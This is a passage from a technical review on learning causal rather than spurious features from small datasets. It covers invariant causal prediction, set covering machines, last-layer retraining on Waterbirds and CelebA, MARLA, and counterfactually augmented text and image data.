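| Dataset | Rows | Columns | Best causal (%) | Best ordinary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 72 | 7,070 | 94.5 | 98.6 |
| Arcene | 100 | 10,000 | 75.3 | 77.2 |
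| Prostate | 102 | 6,033 | 93.0 | 95.0 |
| Breast cancer | 286 | 17,817 | 84.0 | 87.8 |
| Dexter | 300 | 20,000 | 86.7 | 92.0 |
| Dorothea | 800 | 100,000 | 93.5 | 94.6 |

Part of the ordinary methods' lead may be luck. Yu and colleagues ran each ordinary method with eight different numbers of columns, from 5 to 40, and reported the most accurate result, while each causal method determined its own number. On the smallest datasets, accuracy often varied by around 10 percentage points between test runs, so the best of eight results will tend to look better than a single result.

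Even so, the causal methods fail on very small tables. On three datasets with 60 to 96 rows and seven or nine classes, they selected no columns. With nine classes, testing a single yes-or-no column takes 90 rows, even without conditioning on other columns. On the leukaemia data, which has 72 rows, IAMB selected one column and MMPC, which looks for direct causes and effects, selected 1,014, so the result evidently depended more on the algorithm than on the data.

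The test rows also come from the same datasets as the training rows, so these accuracies don't show which columns would still predict the label in another hospital.

### Invariant causal prediction

If the rows come from several environments, one can try to separate the causes in the blanket from the effects. In 2016, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed a method for this called invariant causal prediction (ICP). IRM later applied a similar idea to features that a network learns.

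For every set of columns, including the empty set, ICP tests whether the label's distribution given those columns is the same in every environment. The complete set of direct causes should pass if the environment doesn't affect the label directly. A set tends to fail if it omits a cause that is more common in some environments than in others, or if it includes an effect of the label that the environment also influences. Adding irrelevant columns to the causes makes no difference, so many sets may pass. ICP returns only the columns that appear in every set that passes.

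This last step provides a guarantee. Suppose the test wrongly rejects the true set of causes, S*, in at most 5 per cent of datasets. In the remaining datasets, S* is among the accepted sets, so the columns common to all of them must belong to S*. If Ŝ is the set that ICP returns, then

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 0.95$$

The guarantee covers only false inclusions, so returning no columns always satisfies it. With few rows, the tests have little power to reject any set, and even the empty set may pass. ICP returns only the columns that all accepted sets share, so in that case it returns none.

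The number of tests is another obstacle, because the method tests every subset of the columns, and 20 columns have more than a million subsets. The original version also assumes that the label depends linearly on its causes. A 2018 version drops this assumption but still tests every subset.

### Short rules that hold in every environment

*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (Godon, Bauvin and colleagues, 2023) avoids most of these tests by assuming that the label follows a short list of yes-or-no rules, apart from some noise. For example, a disease might develop only if two particular mutations are both present. The work is motivated by gene studies, where such simple models can resist overfitting even when there are few patients.

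ICSCM extends an older algorithm, the set covering machine. The older algorithm picks the rule, such as "no disease if the first mutation is absent", that best separates out negative examples. It then sets aside the rows that this rule settles and looks for another rule for the rest. ICSCM adds two checks. It accepts a rule only if the share of positive labels among the rows set aside does not differ significantly between environments. It stops adding rules when the remaining rows show no such difference either.

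Godon and colleagues prove that the rules use all of the label's direct causes and none of its effects if their assumptions about the causal structure hold and these checks are free of error. The rules may still include irrelevant columns, which a further round of tests can remove. The number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of candidate rules. Each check applies to the rows that earlier rules have selected, so it doesn't require splitting the table by every combination of columns.

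They tested the method on artificial data with two causes, one effect and a varying number of irrelevant columns. The effect predicted the label better than the causes did. Each of the two environments had 10,000 rows. The table shows how often each method relied on the causes alone, in per cent of 100 runs:

| Method | 1 irrelevant column | 5 irrelevant columns | 6 irrelevant columns | 7 irrelevant columns |
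|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering machine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ICP (2018 version) | 96 | 97 | 9 | 0 |
| ICSCM | 96 | 97 | 96 | 96 |

With 200 irrelevant columns, ICSCM still succeeded in 94 per cent of runs. When ICP failed, it mostly missed causes rather than including wrong columns. Godon and colleagues suspect that ICP's tests lost power because they conditioned on too many columns. The rule of thumb supports this explanation. With seven irrelevant columns, a test that conditions on all ten columns needs 20,480 rows, slightly more than the 20,000 available. With six, it needs only 10,240, but one of the causes is rare in the first environment, so many cells contain far fewer rows than average.

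On four of six real tables with lists of known causes, ICSCM selected more of those causes than the set covering machine did, and on another it selected about as many. Its predictions were less accurate than the set covering machine's on five of the six tables. For hospital readmission among diabetes patients, its error was 46 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the set covering machine and 50 per cent for random guessing. Some loss of accuracy is expected, because the test rows were a random half of the same data, where spurious features still help prediction. Godon and colleagues didn't test whether ICSCM's rules would do better in a new environment.

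None of these tables is small; the real ones have between 26,402 and 2.7 million rows. But we can use the simulation's probabilities to calculate what would happen with 100 rows per environment. The label is positive in 9.5 per cent of rows in one environment and 18.5 per cent in the other. With 100 rows from each, a test would miss this difference in just over half of datasets. ICP would then accept the empty set and select no variables.

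With a small table, ICSCM would do worse than ICP, because ICP tends to give no answer and ICSCM can give a wrong one. ICSCM would first consider a rule based on the effect, because that rule separates the labels best. The evidence against the rule is in the rows where the effect is absent. Among these, the label is positive in about 0.5 per cent of rows in one environment and in none in the other. There are only about 170 rows without the effect in total, so they would contain about 0.5 positive labels on average, and ICSCM would almost always accept the effect as a cause. It would need about 1,000 rows per environment to reject the effect even half the time.

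### Learning from tables with known causes

A model can learn from many other tables whose causes are known instead of relying on one small table. The network that Ton and colleagues use to tell cause from effect does this. It condenses each dataset into a summary, uses the summary to adjust a generator shared across datasets, and picks the direction in which the generator reproduces the data better.

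Ton and colleagues trained a version of the network on 100 artificial datasets and tested it on 200 others of the same kind. The table shows how often it chose the right direction, in per cent, where guessing would give 50:

| How X determines Y | 1,500 points | 500 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random smooth curves | 78 | 80 | 73 |
| Linear and polynomial functions, with varied noise | 75 | 73 | 72 |
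| Random neural networks | 70 | 70 | 72 |

Accuracy hardly depended on the number of points, but more than a quarter of the answers were wrong even with 100 points. The training datasets also resembled the test datasets more closely than one could expect in practice. The network has to choose between "X causes Y" and "Y causes X", so both answers are wrong if a confounder explains the whole correlation, as when the photographer's region determines both the ground and the animal.

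Kim, Skok Gibbs and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Targeted Cause Discovery with Data-Driven Learning*, apply the same approach to thousands of variables. They simulate gene activity in random networks of 1,000 genes and train a neural network to identify all the genes that influence a given gene, directly or indirectly. Because indirect causes count, a gene A that affects gene C through gene B is a cause of C whether or not B is among the genes being examined. The neural network can therefore examine a small subset of genes at a time and average its scores over many subsets.

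The model was tested on simulated data from the gene network of the bacterium *E. coli*, which has 1,565 genes. The data contained ten measurements with each gene switched off and 500 with no intervention, about 16,000 rows in all. The model's AUC for telling true causes from other genes was 0.946 with the cleanest data and 0.715 with the noisiest. The AUC fell by a similar amount on random networks like those in the training data, so noise is a more likely explanation for the drop than the unfamiliar network.

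Interventions mattered a great deal. In a separate set of tests, Kim and colleagues replaced the interventions with the same number of rows of ordinary observations. The AUC was only 0.653, and the neural network chose the right direction for 68 per cent of causal pairs. With a single measurement for each switched-off gene, the AUC was 0.901. For a given number of rows, spreading them over many interventions evidently helps.

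Results on real human cells are harder to judge because nobody knows the full gene network. Kim and colleagues examined the 20 genes, out of 1,868, that the neural network ranked highest as causes of activity in MYC, a gene involved in many cancers. A protein database links 18 of them to MYC, but it doesn't record which gene affects which. Published studies support a causal relationship for six, and they identify at least two of the supposed causes as effects of MYC.

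Unlabelled data can help in a different way. *Causal Inference from Small High-dimensional Datasets* (Aoki and Ester, 2022) estimates the effect of a treatment from a small table, using a larger one that has the same columns but no treatments or outcomes. The larger table helps a network condense the columns into a few useful features, and Aoki and Ester report that this improves the estimates. The method assumes that the columns include every confounder. It doesn't select causes, because the analyst has already chosen the treatment.

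### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN, published in Nature in 2025, is a neural network that also learns from artificial tables, but it learns to predict labels. It was pretrained on millions of tables, many generated from random causal models. Given the labelled rows of a new table, it predicts the missing labels of other rows without further training. It is designed for small tables, with up to about 10,000 rows.

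Training on data from causal models doesn't by itself teach a network to rely on causes. When the rows to be predicted come from the same causal model as the labelled ones, the most accurate predictions use the whole Markov blanket, including the effects. In the lung cancer example, a network trained this way should learn to use the cough. Kim and colleagues' network learns to distinguish causes from effects because its training labels mark which genes are causes, whereas ignoring effects wouldn't improve the accuracy of a network trained only to predict a column.

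High accuracy on small tables doesn't show that TabPFN has identified the causes of the label. A more informative test would change how an effect depends on the label and measure how much accuracy falls. For example, adding patients with flu to a lung cancer dataset would make a cough a less reliable sign of cancer. If all the labelled rows come from before the change, they contain no evidence of it.

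## Adapting a pretrained model with few examples

TabPFN can work with small tables because it has already learned from millions of others. Image and language models pretrained on large general collections have a similar advantage. They already compute many features, and if the causal feature is among them, a small dataset only has to show which feature to use, rather than teach the model to detect it.

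### Birds on a grey background

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether networks that rely on the background can nevertheless recognise birds. They took a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of matching backgrounds. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent:

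| Training images | Tested on ordinary backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent matching backgrounds | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95 per cent matching backgrounds | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100 per cent matching backgrounds | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network trained without counterexamples misclassified more than 60 per cent of its worst group on ordinary images, but only 6 per cent when the backgrounds were replaced with grey. It could recognise the birds, but the background usually had more influence on its prediction. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

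The bird features may have come from ImageNet rather than from Waterbirds. To see what happens without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues used Dominoes, a set of images that each show one picture above another. The top picture is a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom picture, which determines the label, shows another digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle. When the top picture matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was zero. But a new classifier fitted to the network's features could identify the bottom picture if it showed a digit or clothing. With vehicles, this worked well only if the training set had included some counterexamples.

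The network could achieve some of this success without learning about the bottom picture. Features from a network trained only to tell 0 from 1 could also separate 7 from 9 with 92.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 99 per cent for features from a network trained on the stacked images.

### Refitting the last layer

The last layer of a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Last-layer retraining changes only these weights. One first trains the whole network in the ordinary way, then freezes everything except the last layer and fits a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. For two classes, the new weights w and constant b minimise

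$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\big)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|$$

Here m is the number of balanced images, z_i is the list of d features for image i, and y_i is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The last term is the lasso's penalty. In the balanced set the background doesn't predict the label, so giving weight to background features helps little.

On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, slightly above group DRO's 91.4 per cent. On CelebA, it rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both datasets, because background and gender help classify images distributed like the training set.

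The balanced set for Waterbirds had about 500 images, roughly 125 from each group, while the ResNet50 has 2,048 features. The earlier formula gives a largest chance correlation of about 0.17. The penalty evidently helps against these chance correlations, since worst-group accuracy fell to 87.7 per cent without it. Kirichenko and colleagues also fitted ten classifiers to different balanced subsets and averaged their weights.

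In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) suggest why changing only the last layer is enough. They refitted the last layer of a Waterbirds network once to identify the bird and once to identify the background. The bird classifier gave substantial weight to 135 features and the background classifier to 72, but they shared only six, so lowering the weights on the background features does little damage to bird recognition. In a simpler experiment with artificial data, refitting on balanced examples reduced the average weight on spurious features from 0.97 to 0.01, but on causal features only from 1.53 to 0.57.

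### The supply of balanced examples

Someone has to label both the bird and the background in every image of the balanced set. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) states that last-layer retraining needs a small dataset unaffected by spurious features. Even a small dataset of this kind may be hard to collect. For example, the balanced set contains about 125 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the whole training set.

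Kirichenko and colleagues also tried taking the balanced set from the training images. On Waterbirds, this limited the set to 56 images per group, but worst-group accuracy was still 90.2 per cent, although they chose the settings on the balanced validation set. On CelebA it was 80.7 per cent, well below the 88.3 per cent with new images. They attribute the difference to the network having already trained on the rare examples, which makes its features for them differ from its features for new images of the same kind.

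It can help to leave rare examples out of the first stage of training and use them only to refit the last layer. When Kirichenko and colleagues did this with the blond men in CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 80.7 to 89.0 per cent. Doing the same on Waterbirds with both rare groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, made almost no difference.

A random sample of 100 Waterbirds images might provide a balanced set of only four photographs, and none of these experiments used a set that small. Even with eight photographs, two from each group, one would expect 16 out of 2,048 random yes-or-no features to separate the two classes perfectly. This is only a rough guide, because a network's features are neither random nor yes-or-no, but it shows that balancing the backgrounds rules out one wrong feature and may leave many others.

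### How much pretraining contributes

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied where the features came from, while always fitting the last layer on balanced validation images. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent:

| Source of the features | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset itself | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| ImageNet only | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| The dataset itself only | 53.9 | 85.0 |

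Success on Waterbirds depended almost entirely on pretraining. The training set was too small for learning good bird features from scratch, and training on it as well as ImageNet improved worst-group accuracy by only about four points over ImageNet alone. ImageNet includes dozens of kinds of bird, so it is unusually good preparation for this task. CelebA is large enough for a network to learn useful features without pretraining, and ImageNet's features alone were much less suitable for recognising hair colour.

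Pretraining also affects how strongly a network comes to rely on a spurious feature in the first place. Qiu and colleagues calculate how much a spurious feature slows the learning of a causal one. Suppose the spurious feature matches the label in a share λ of examples, and the network already predicts the label from it with confidence λ. Matching examples then have little error left to correct, and counterexamples have a lot but are rare. Under some simplifying assumptions, the training signal for the causal feature shrinks by a factor of

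$$4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

In Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird type in 95 per cent of training images (λ = 0.95), the causal feature initially improves at about a fifth (0.19) of the speed it would with no correlation (λ = 0.5). Qiu and colleagues found that slower learning also led to worse final performance when the dataset was limited.

A pretrained network may avoid much of this delay because it can already detect the causal feature. Qiu and colleagues compared pretrained and randomly initialised ResNet50 networks on Dominoes images labelled car or truck. The pretrained networks relied little on the top picture, whether it was easy or hard to recognise and whether its correlation with the label was moderate or strong. The randomly initialised networks relied on it much more. On Waterbirds, the randomly initialised network didn't learn to recognise the birds at all.

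These comparisons show that pretraining helps when the pretraining data contain something close to the causal feature, as ImageNet does for vehicles and birds. They don't show that it would help as much with a new disease, for example.

### Correcting a classifier along a few directions

Refitting all the last-layer weights on a small dataset can go wrong in many ways. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces MARLA, a method that restricts the change to a few directions in feature space. MARLA also doesn't need group labels.

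MARLA trains a network on 80 per cent of the training set and keeps the rest for adaptation. For each image in the adaptation set, it takes the probability p_i that the network gives to the correct label, and weights the image in proportion to

$$e^{\gamma(1-p_i)}$$

where γ controls how much the difficult images count. A network that relies on the background gives low probabilities to many counterexamples, so they receive extra weight without anyone having to identify them. MARLA then finds the k directions in which the features of the weighted images vary most, and learns a correction to the network's scores along those directions:

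$$f_{\text{new}}(x)=f(x)+A^{\top}V_k^{\top}z(x)$$

Here f(x) is the original list of class scores, z(x) is the list of features, and V_k contains the chosen directions. Training adjusts only A. With ten directions and two classes, A has 20 numbers, while a full last layer on a ResNet50 has 4,096 weights.

The restriction made a large difference. This table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent when the developers used no group labels, with the standard deviation over three runs:

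| Method | Waterbirds | CheXpert (chest X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 41.7 ± 3.4 |
| Adapting the whole last layer | 82.0 ± 4.5 | 56.4 ± 9.1 |
| MARLA | 90.1 ± 0.1 | 75.3 ± 0.4 |

On CelebA, MARLA raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6 to 82.8 per cent. The gain was only 0.9 points on a registry of heart patients, where ordinary training already reached 93.3 per cent. On CheXpert, average accuracy fell from 88.6 to 79.6 per cent.

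In experiments with artificial data, the correction needed at least as many directions as there were rare groups to correct separately. Choosing the directions without giving difficult examples extra weight didn't help, no matter how many directions the correction used.

The Waterbirds result does not use group labels, but it does depend on counterexamples in the validation set. Gourabathina and colleagues chose k and γ by validation accuracy on the worse of the two classes. Half of the standard Waterbirds validation set consists of counterexamples, so a classifier that relies on the background does badly on both classes. The counterexamples therefore affect the choice of k and γ, even though they are not labelled. A validation set with 5 per cent counterexamples would be much less useful for making this choice.

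The adaptation set was a fifth of the Waterbirds training set, or about 960 images with around 48 counterexamples. A fifth of a 100-image training set would be 20 images with about one counterexample, which is hardly enough to estimate a direction that counterexamples share. Difficult images can also be mislabeled, as in the coreset experiments by Dharmasiri and colleagues.

### When the right feature is missing or outweighed

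Both methods assume that the causal feature reaches the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes before that layer. They select features from all the layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. With a very small dataset, however, having more candidate features makes it more likely that some will match the labels by chance.

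Refitting also recovers less when the spurious feature is nearly as complex as the causal one. Qiu and colleagues built a harder version of Dominoes in which the label was cat or dog and the spurious picture was a car or a truck. On balanced test data, refitting raised accuracy from about 69 to 78 per cent, while a network trained on balanced data from the start reached 85 per cent.

Pretraining can introduce its own spurious associations. Most ImageNet photographs of butterflies include flowers, and most photographs of tench, a kind of fish, include the person who caught the fish. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a network trained on ImageNet on objects pasted onto backgrounds from other classes. It assigned 14.8 per cent of the images to the background's class. Refitting the last layer on images with random backgrounds reduced this to 11.2 per cent.

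Reliance on texture was harder to correct. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, people usually classify it by shape. An ImageNet-trained ResNet50 did so in only 21.4 per cent of its decisions. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted its last layer on a version of ImageNet with the original textures removed, which raised the share of shape-based decisions to 34.0 per cent. A network trained entirely on those altered images reached 81.4 per cent. The refitting used 1.2 million images, so a shortage of examples can't explain the remaining preference for texture.

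A handful of examples is much less likely to override such a preference. If every photograph of a new animal shows both its shape and its fur, both features fit the labels, and a network that favours texture will probably rely on the fur. Yue and colleagues found that a stronger pretrained network did worse on unusual query photographs, which suggests the same problem.

### Language models and examples in the prompt

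Kirichenko and colleagues also applied last-layer retraining to BERT, a 2018 language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia. In the MultiNLI task, the model must classify whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "no" and "never" appear mostly in contradictions, so BERT can use them as a shortcut. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9 to 74.7 per cent. On CivilComments, where mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are correlated with toxic comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6 to 70.1 per cent.

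Gourabathina and colleagues also used BERT. Without group labels, MARLA improved worst-group accuracy from 66.4 to 69.7 per cent on MultiNLI and from 63.2 to 71.6 per cent on CivilComments.

The gains on MultiNLI may be smaller than those on images of birds pasted onto backgrounds because the spurious words in MultiNLI also carry meaning. Qiu and colleagues note that removing a negative word can change what a sentence means. The word "never" is therefore partly a causal feature and partly a spurious one, so a method that lowers its weight also discards useful information.

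These results are weak evidence about learning from small datasets, because BERT was first trained on more than 200,000 labelled examples for each task. The balanced set for MultiNLI was also fairly large. The smallest of the six groups had 613 validation examples, which allows a balanced set of about 3,700. BERT is also far smaller than current language models.

Current models can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning, and TabPFN uses the rows of a table in much the same way. The examples can be just as ambiguous as photographs. Suppose a prompt contains two film reviews labelled A, both favourable and both about the acting, and two labelled B, both unfavourable and both about the plot. A favourable review of the plot could belong to either class, so the model's answer depends on what it learned earlier.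 Replacing A and B with "positive" and "negative" would resolve the ambiguity, because the model has already learned what those words mean.

Earlier training can also determine whether a model uses the content of a prompt. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Kawata and colleagues on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer trained on sufficiently diverse data learns to look up information by its content, which also works on new kinds of sequence. With less diverse data, it learns to look in a particular position, which fails on new kinds of sequence. The change is abrupt. The result concerns training data, so it doesn't measure how today's language models interpret an ambiguous prompt.

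### Children and a network with one to six labels

Children also bring strong expectations to a new category. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) compared 24 children aged five to seven with a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet50. Both had to learn invented categories, such as "modi", from six pairs of pictures, with labels on one, three or all six pairs. Size, shape or surface pattern defined each category.

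In the easy version, the pairs isolated the defining feature. Two modis might share only their stripes, while a modi and a non-modi differed only in pattern. In the hard version, two modis also had the same colour, and a modi and a non-modi differed in several ways, so other features could seem to explain the labels. The table shows the scores in per cent:

| Defining feature | Version | Children, one label | Children, six labels | Network, one label | Network, six labels |
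|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Easy | 100 | 96 | 53 | 80 |
| Shape | Hard | 79 | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Pattern | Easy | 100 | 100 | 68 | 90 |
| Pattern | Hard | 81 | 82 | 72 | 93 |
| Size | Easy | 69 | 100 | 91 | 90 |
| Size | Hard | 56 | 48 | 100 | 100 |

Children learned shape categories from a single labelled pair, consistent with earlier evidence that they tend to extend new words by shape. Size was easiest for the network and shape was hardest. Extra labels did not reliably improve the children's performance overall, but they helped the network, mainly with pattern and the easy version of shape.

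The scores aren't strictly comparable. For unlabelled pairs, the network was told whether the two objects belonged to the same category, while the children were only asked to look at them. The children were scored on the share of six category members they picked out, so choosing too many objects apparently didn't lower their score, whereas the network had to classify every picture correctly. Each of the children's percentages also comes from only about eight children.

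The difference between features is still too large to dismiss. The children's preference for shape let them learn from one label, but it didn't help when size defined the category and other features varied too. Qiu and Leong leave pretraining to future work, so the experiment doesn't show whether a pretrained network would have learned shape as quickly as the children. With all six labels in the hard version, the children scored 48 per cent on size and the network scored 60 per cent on shape.

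## Getting counterfactual examples and explanations from people

Last-layer retraining needs a balanced set of examples, and a small dataset may have too few counterexamples to make one. People can create the missing counterexamples by editing existing examples until the label changes. They can also explain which features matter, though researchers have had less success training models on explanations.

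### Film reviews with the opposite verdict

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid online workers to rewrite IMDb film reviews. Each worker had to make a favourable review unfavourable, or the reverse, while keeping it coherent and changing nothing unnecessary. In one review that complained about a scene in a sports film, the worker replaced "worst" with "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Each revised review is a counterfactual example because it shows what the writer might have written if they had held the opposite opinion. The final dataset has 2,440 pairs of reviews, with 1,707 for training, 245 for choosing settings and 488 for testing.

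Genre is a spurious feature in these reviews. Linear classifiers trained on the originals associated "horror" with unfavourable reviews and "romantic" with favourable ones. The workers did not change such words, so an unfavourable review of a horror film became a favourable one that was still about a horror film.

To see why this helps, suppose a spurious feature matches the label in a share λ of the originals. If the workers reverse every label and leave the feature alone, it matches in a share 1 − λ of the revisions. In the combined data it therefore matches in a share of

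$$\frac{\lambda+(1-\lambda)}{2}=\frac{1}{2}$$

With 100 originals and λ = 0.95, the originals contain five counterexamples and the revisions add 95. Finding another 95 by random sampling would take about 1,900 ordinary examples. The calculation applies to every feature the workers leave unchanged, including chance correlations and features nobody has noticed. Reweighting requires someone to label the spurious feature first.

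A pair also narrows down the possible explanations for a label. Suppose a single yes-or-no feature out of 1,000 determines the label, and a review and its revision differ in only ten of these features. The feature that determines the label must be one of those ten. By the earlier formula for random features, two random examples would leave about 500 candidates, and it would take about eight examples to leave fewer than ten.

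### Accuracy on originals and revisions

Kaushik and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on originals, revisions or both. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a linear classifier and for BERT:

| Training reviews | Linear, tested on originals | Linear, tested on revisions | BERT, tested on originals | BERT, tested on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
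| 1,707 revisions | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,414) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The linear classifier trained on originals did no better than guessing on the revisions, and doubling the number of originals barely helped. BERT lost much less accuracy, perhaps because its pretraining text contained many exceptions to the spurious patterns.

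The same pool of workers wrote the revised training and test reviews and may have favoured certain words, so the revised test reviews are not a neutral test. BERT could tell originals from revisions with 77.3 per cent accuracy, which shows that the revisions have distinctive patterns. Text from other sources is a better test. Kaushik and colleagues compared classifiers trained on pairs with classifiers trained on an equal number of originals, using Amazon product reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. Training on pairs gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons. For BERT, it raised accuracy from 80.0 to 85.1 per cent on Amazon, from 79.3 to 82.9 per cent on Twitter, and from 85.3 to 89.4 per cent on Yelp.

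### When revisions did no better than ordinary examples

Kaushik and colleagues also had workers revise examples from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MultiNLI. The workers wrote four revisions of each original, two for each sentence in the pair. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on this data and tested it on MultiNLI, whose sentences come from more varied sources. RoBERTa is a language model similar to BERT but pretrained on more text. Training on 8,300 originals and revisions gave better results than training on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than training on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples.

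Revisions repeat most of the original text, so they add less variety than new examples do. The revised dataset contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary one. Huang and colleagues also found that the revisions made RoBERTa less accurate on test sentences with an irrelevant negative phrase at the end.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) attributes the missing gain to which features workers choose to edit. Suppose one sentence says that two children are eating pizza, and a second says that two children are eating. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence makes it contradict the first, but so does changing "two" to "three". If all the workers change the verb, the number stays the same while the label changes. A model trained on these pairs learns to ignore the number,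 just as a model trained on the film reviews learns to ignore the genre. Joshi and He prove that, in a simple linear model, revisions that cover too few of the causal features can be worse than no revisions.

Joshi and He tested this by sorting the SNLI revisions by type, such as inserting words or adding a negation. RoBERTa trained on 700 originals and 700 revisions that only inserted words was 79.3 per cent accurate on new examples of that type, but 55.0 per cent on examples where the edit changed a negation. When trained on 1,400 ordinary examples instead, it scored 74.9 and 69.3 per cent on the same two tests. When they used more types of edit without increasing the number of examples, accuracy on MultiNLI rose.

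Asking several people to revise each example might therefore help. When two workers revised the same film review, their edits overlapped at only about a quarter of the positions that either of them changed. Film reviews may suffer less from this problem than sentence pairs, because reversing a whole review usually means changing many expressions of opinion, while a single word can reverse the relation between two sentences.

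Revisions seem more useful for small datasets than for large ones. Training on revised SNLI examples improved accuracy on MultiNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. The benefit also depended on pretraining. BERT's accuracy was 60.2 per cent with revised data and 59.7 per cent with ordinary data, a difference within the margin of error. RoBERTa was less accurate with revised data (70.0 per cent) than with ordinary data (73.8 per cent).

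In the originals, as in MultiNLI, negative words appeared mostly in contradictions, and the revisions even strengthened this spurious correlation. Accuracy on sentence pairs that contained a negative word but were not contradictions fell from 63.3 to 55.7 per cent.

### Removing the object or changing the background

For photographs, a person can mark the object and leave the editing to software. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) uses such marks to edit photographs in two ways. The first is to remove the object and fill the gap to match the background, so a photograph of a cat becomes an example of "not a cat". The second is to keep the cat and change the background, for example by shuffling its pixels, so the label remains "cat".

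If r is 1 for pixels in the marked region and 0 elsewhere, and x̂ is the replacement material, the two pictures are

$$x_{\text{removed}}=(1-r)\odot x+r\odot\hat{x},\qquad x_{\text{changed}}=r\odot x+(1-r)\odot\hat{x}$$

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Training on the first picture penalises the network for still predicting "cat", while training on the second rewards it for predicting "cat" on an unfamiliar background.

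Chang and colleagues tested this on about 45,000 photographs in nine broad classes. The table shows accuracy in per cent on ordinary test photographs and on ones whose backgrounds come from a different class:

| Training data | Ordinary backgrounds | Backgrounds from another class |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 82.0 | 47.5 |
| Plus pictures with the object removed | 80.5 | 50.0 |
| Plus pictures with the background shuffled | 83.5 | 53.3 |
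| Plus both | 81.2 | 54.2 |

Part of the gain from shuffling probably comes from training on each object more often, since accuracy rose on ordinary photographs as well. Chang and colleagues measured reliance on the background more directly by inserting another class's background and checking how much the predicted probability of that class rose. It rose by 10.1 percentage points after ordinary training, 9.2 with shuffled backgrounds and 7.4 with removed objects. Removing objects therefore reduced reliance on the background more than shuffling did, although shuffling gave higher accuracy.

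Editing can also create new shortcuts. When Chang and colleagues removed an object, they filled a rectangle instead of the object's outline, because a cat-shaped patch would still reveal that the picture had contained a cat. The choice of filling also affected accuracy. Copying a piece of the background into the gap lowered accuracy on mismatched backgrounds to 45.9 per cent, which was worse than with ordinary training.

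### Having models write the counterfactuals

An image generator that produces more pictures like its training data reproduces the correlations in that data. In *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020) therefore find changes to the generator's internal settings that alter the viewpoint or background, and apply the same changes to every class so that neither depends on the class. Adding these pictures to the ImageNet training data gave 39.3 per cent accuracy on ObjectNet, a record at the time. ObjectNet is a test set designed to break common links between objects and their surroundings. The method doesn't require anyone to mark the objects, but the generator needs a large image collection to learn from.

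More recent methods often start with a pretrained generator. *DDB* (2025) uses a text-to-image model to edit selected regions of photographs and produce rare combinations, such as a waterbird on land, then filters out unsuitable results. *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2024) finds the regions that a classifier wrongly relies on and generates new training pictures from them, without labels for the spurious feature.

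A generator can pass on a bias in its training data. Suppose a disease is more common at one hospital in that data. If the generator has learned only which properties go together, a request to add the disease to an X-ray may also add that hospital's markings. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) compares such a generator with one that holds every other recorded property fixed and one that changes only the properties that the disease affects according to a causal graph. It reports that the causal version can make the resulting classifiers more accurate and less sensitive to bias in the dataset. However, this version requires knowing the causal graph, which is harder to check with a small dataset.

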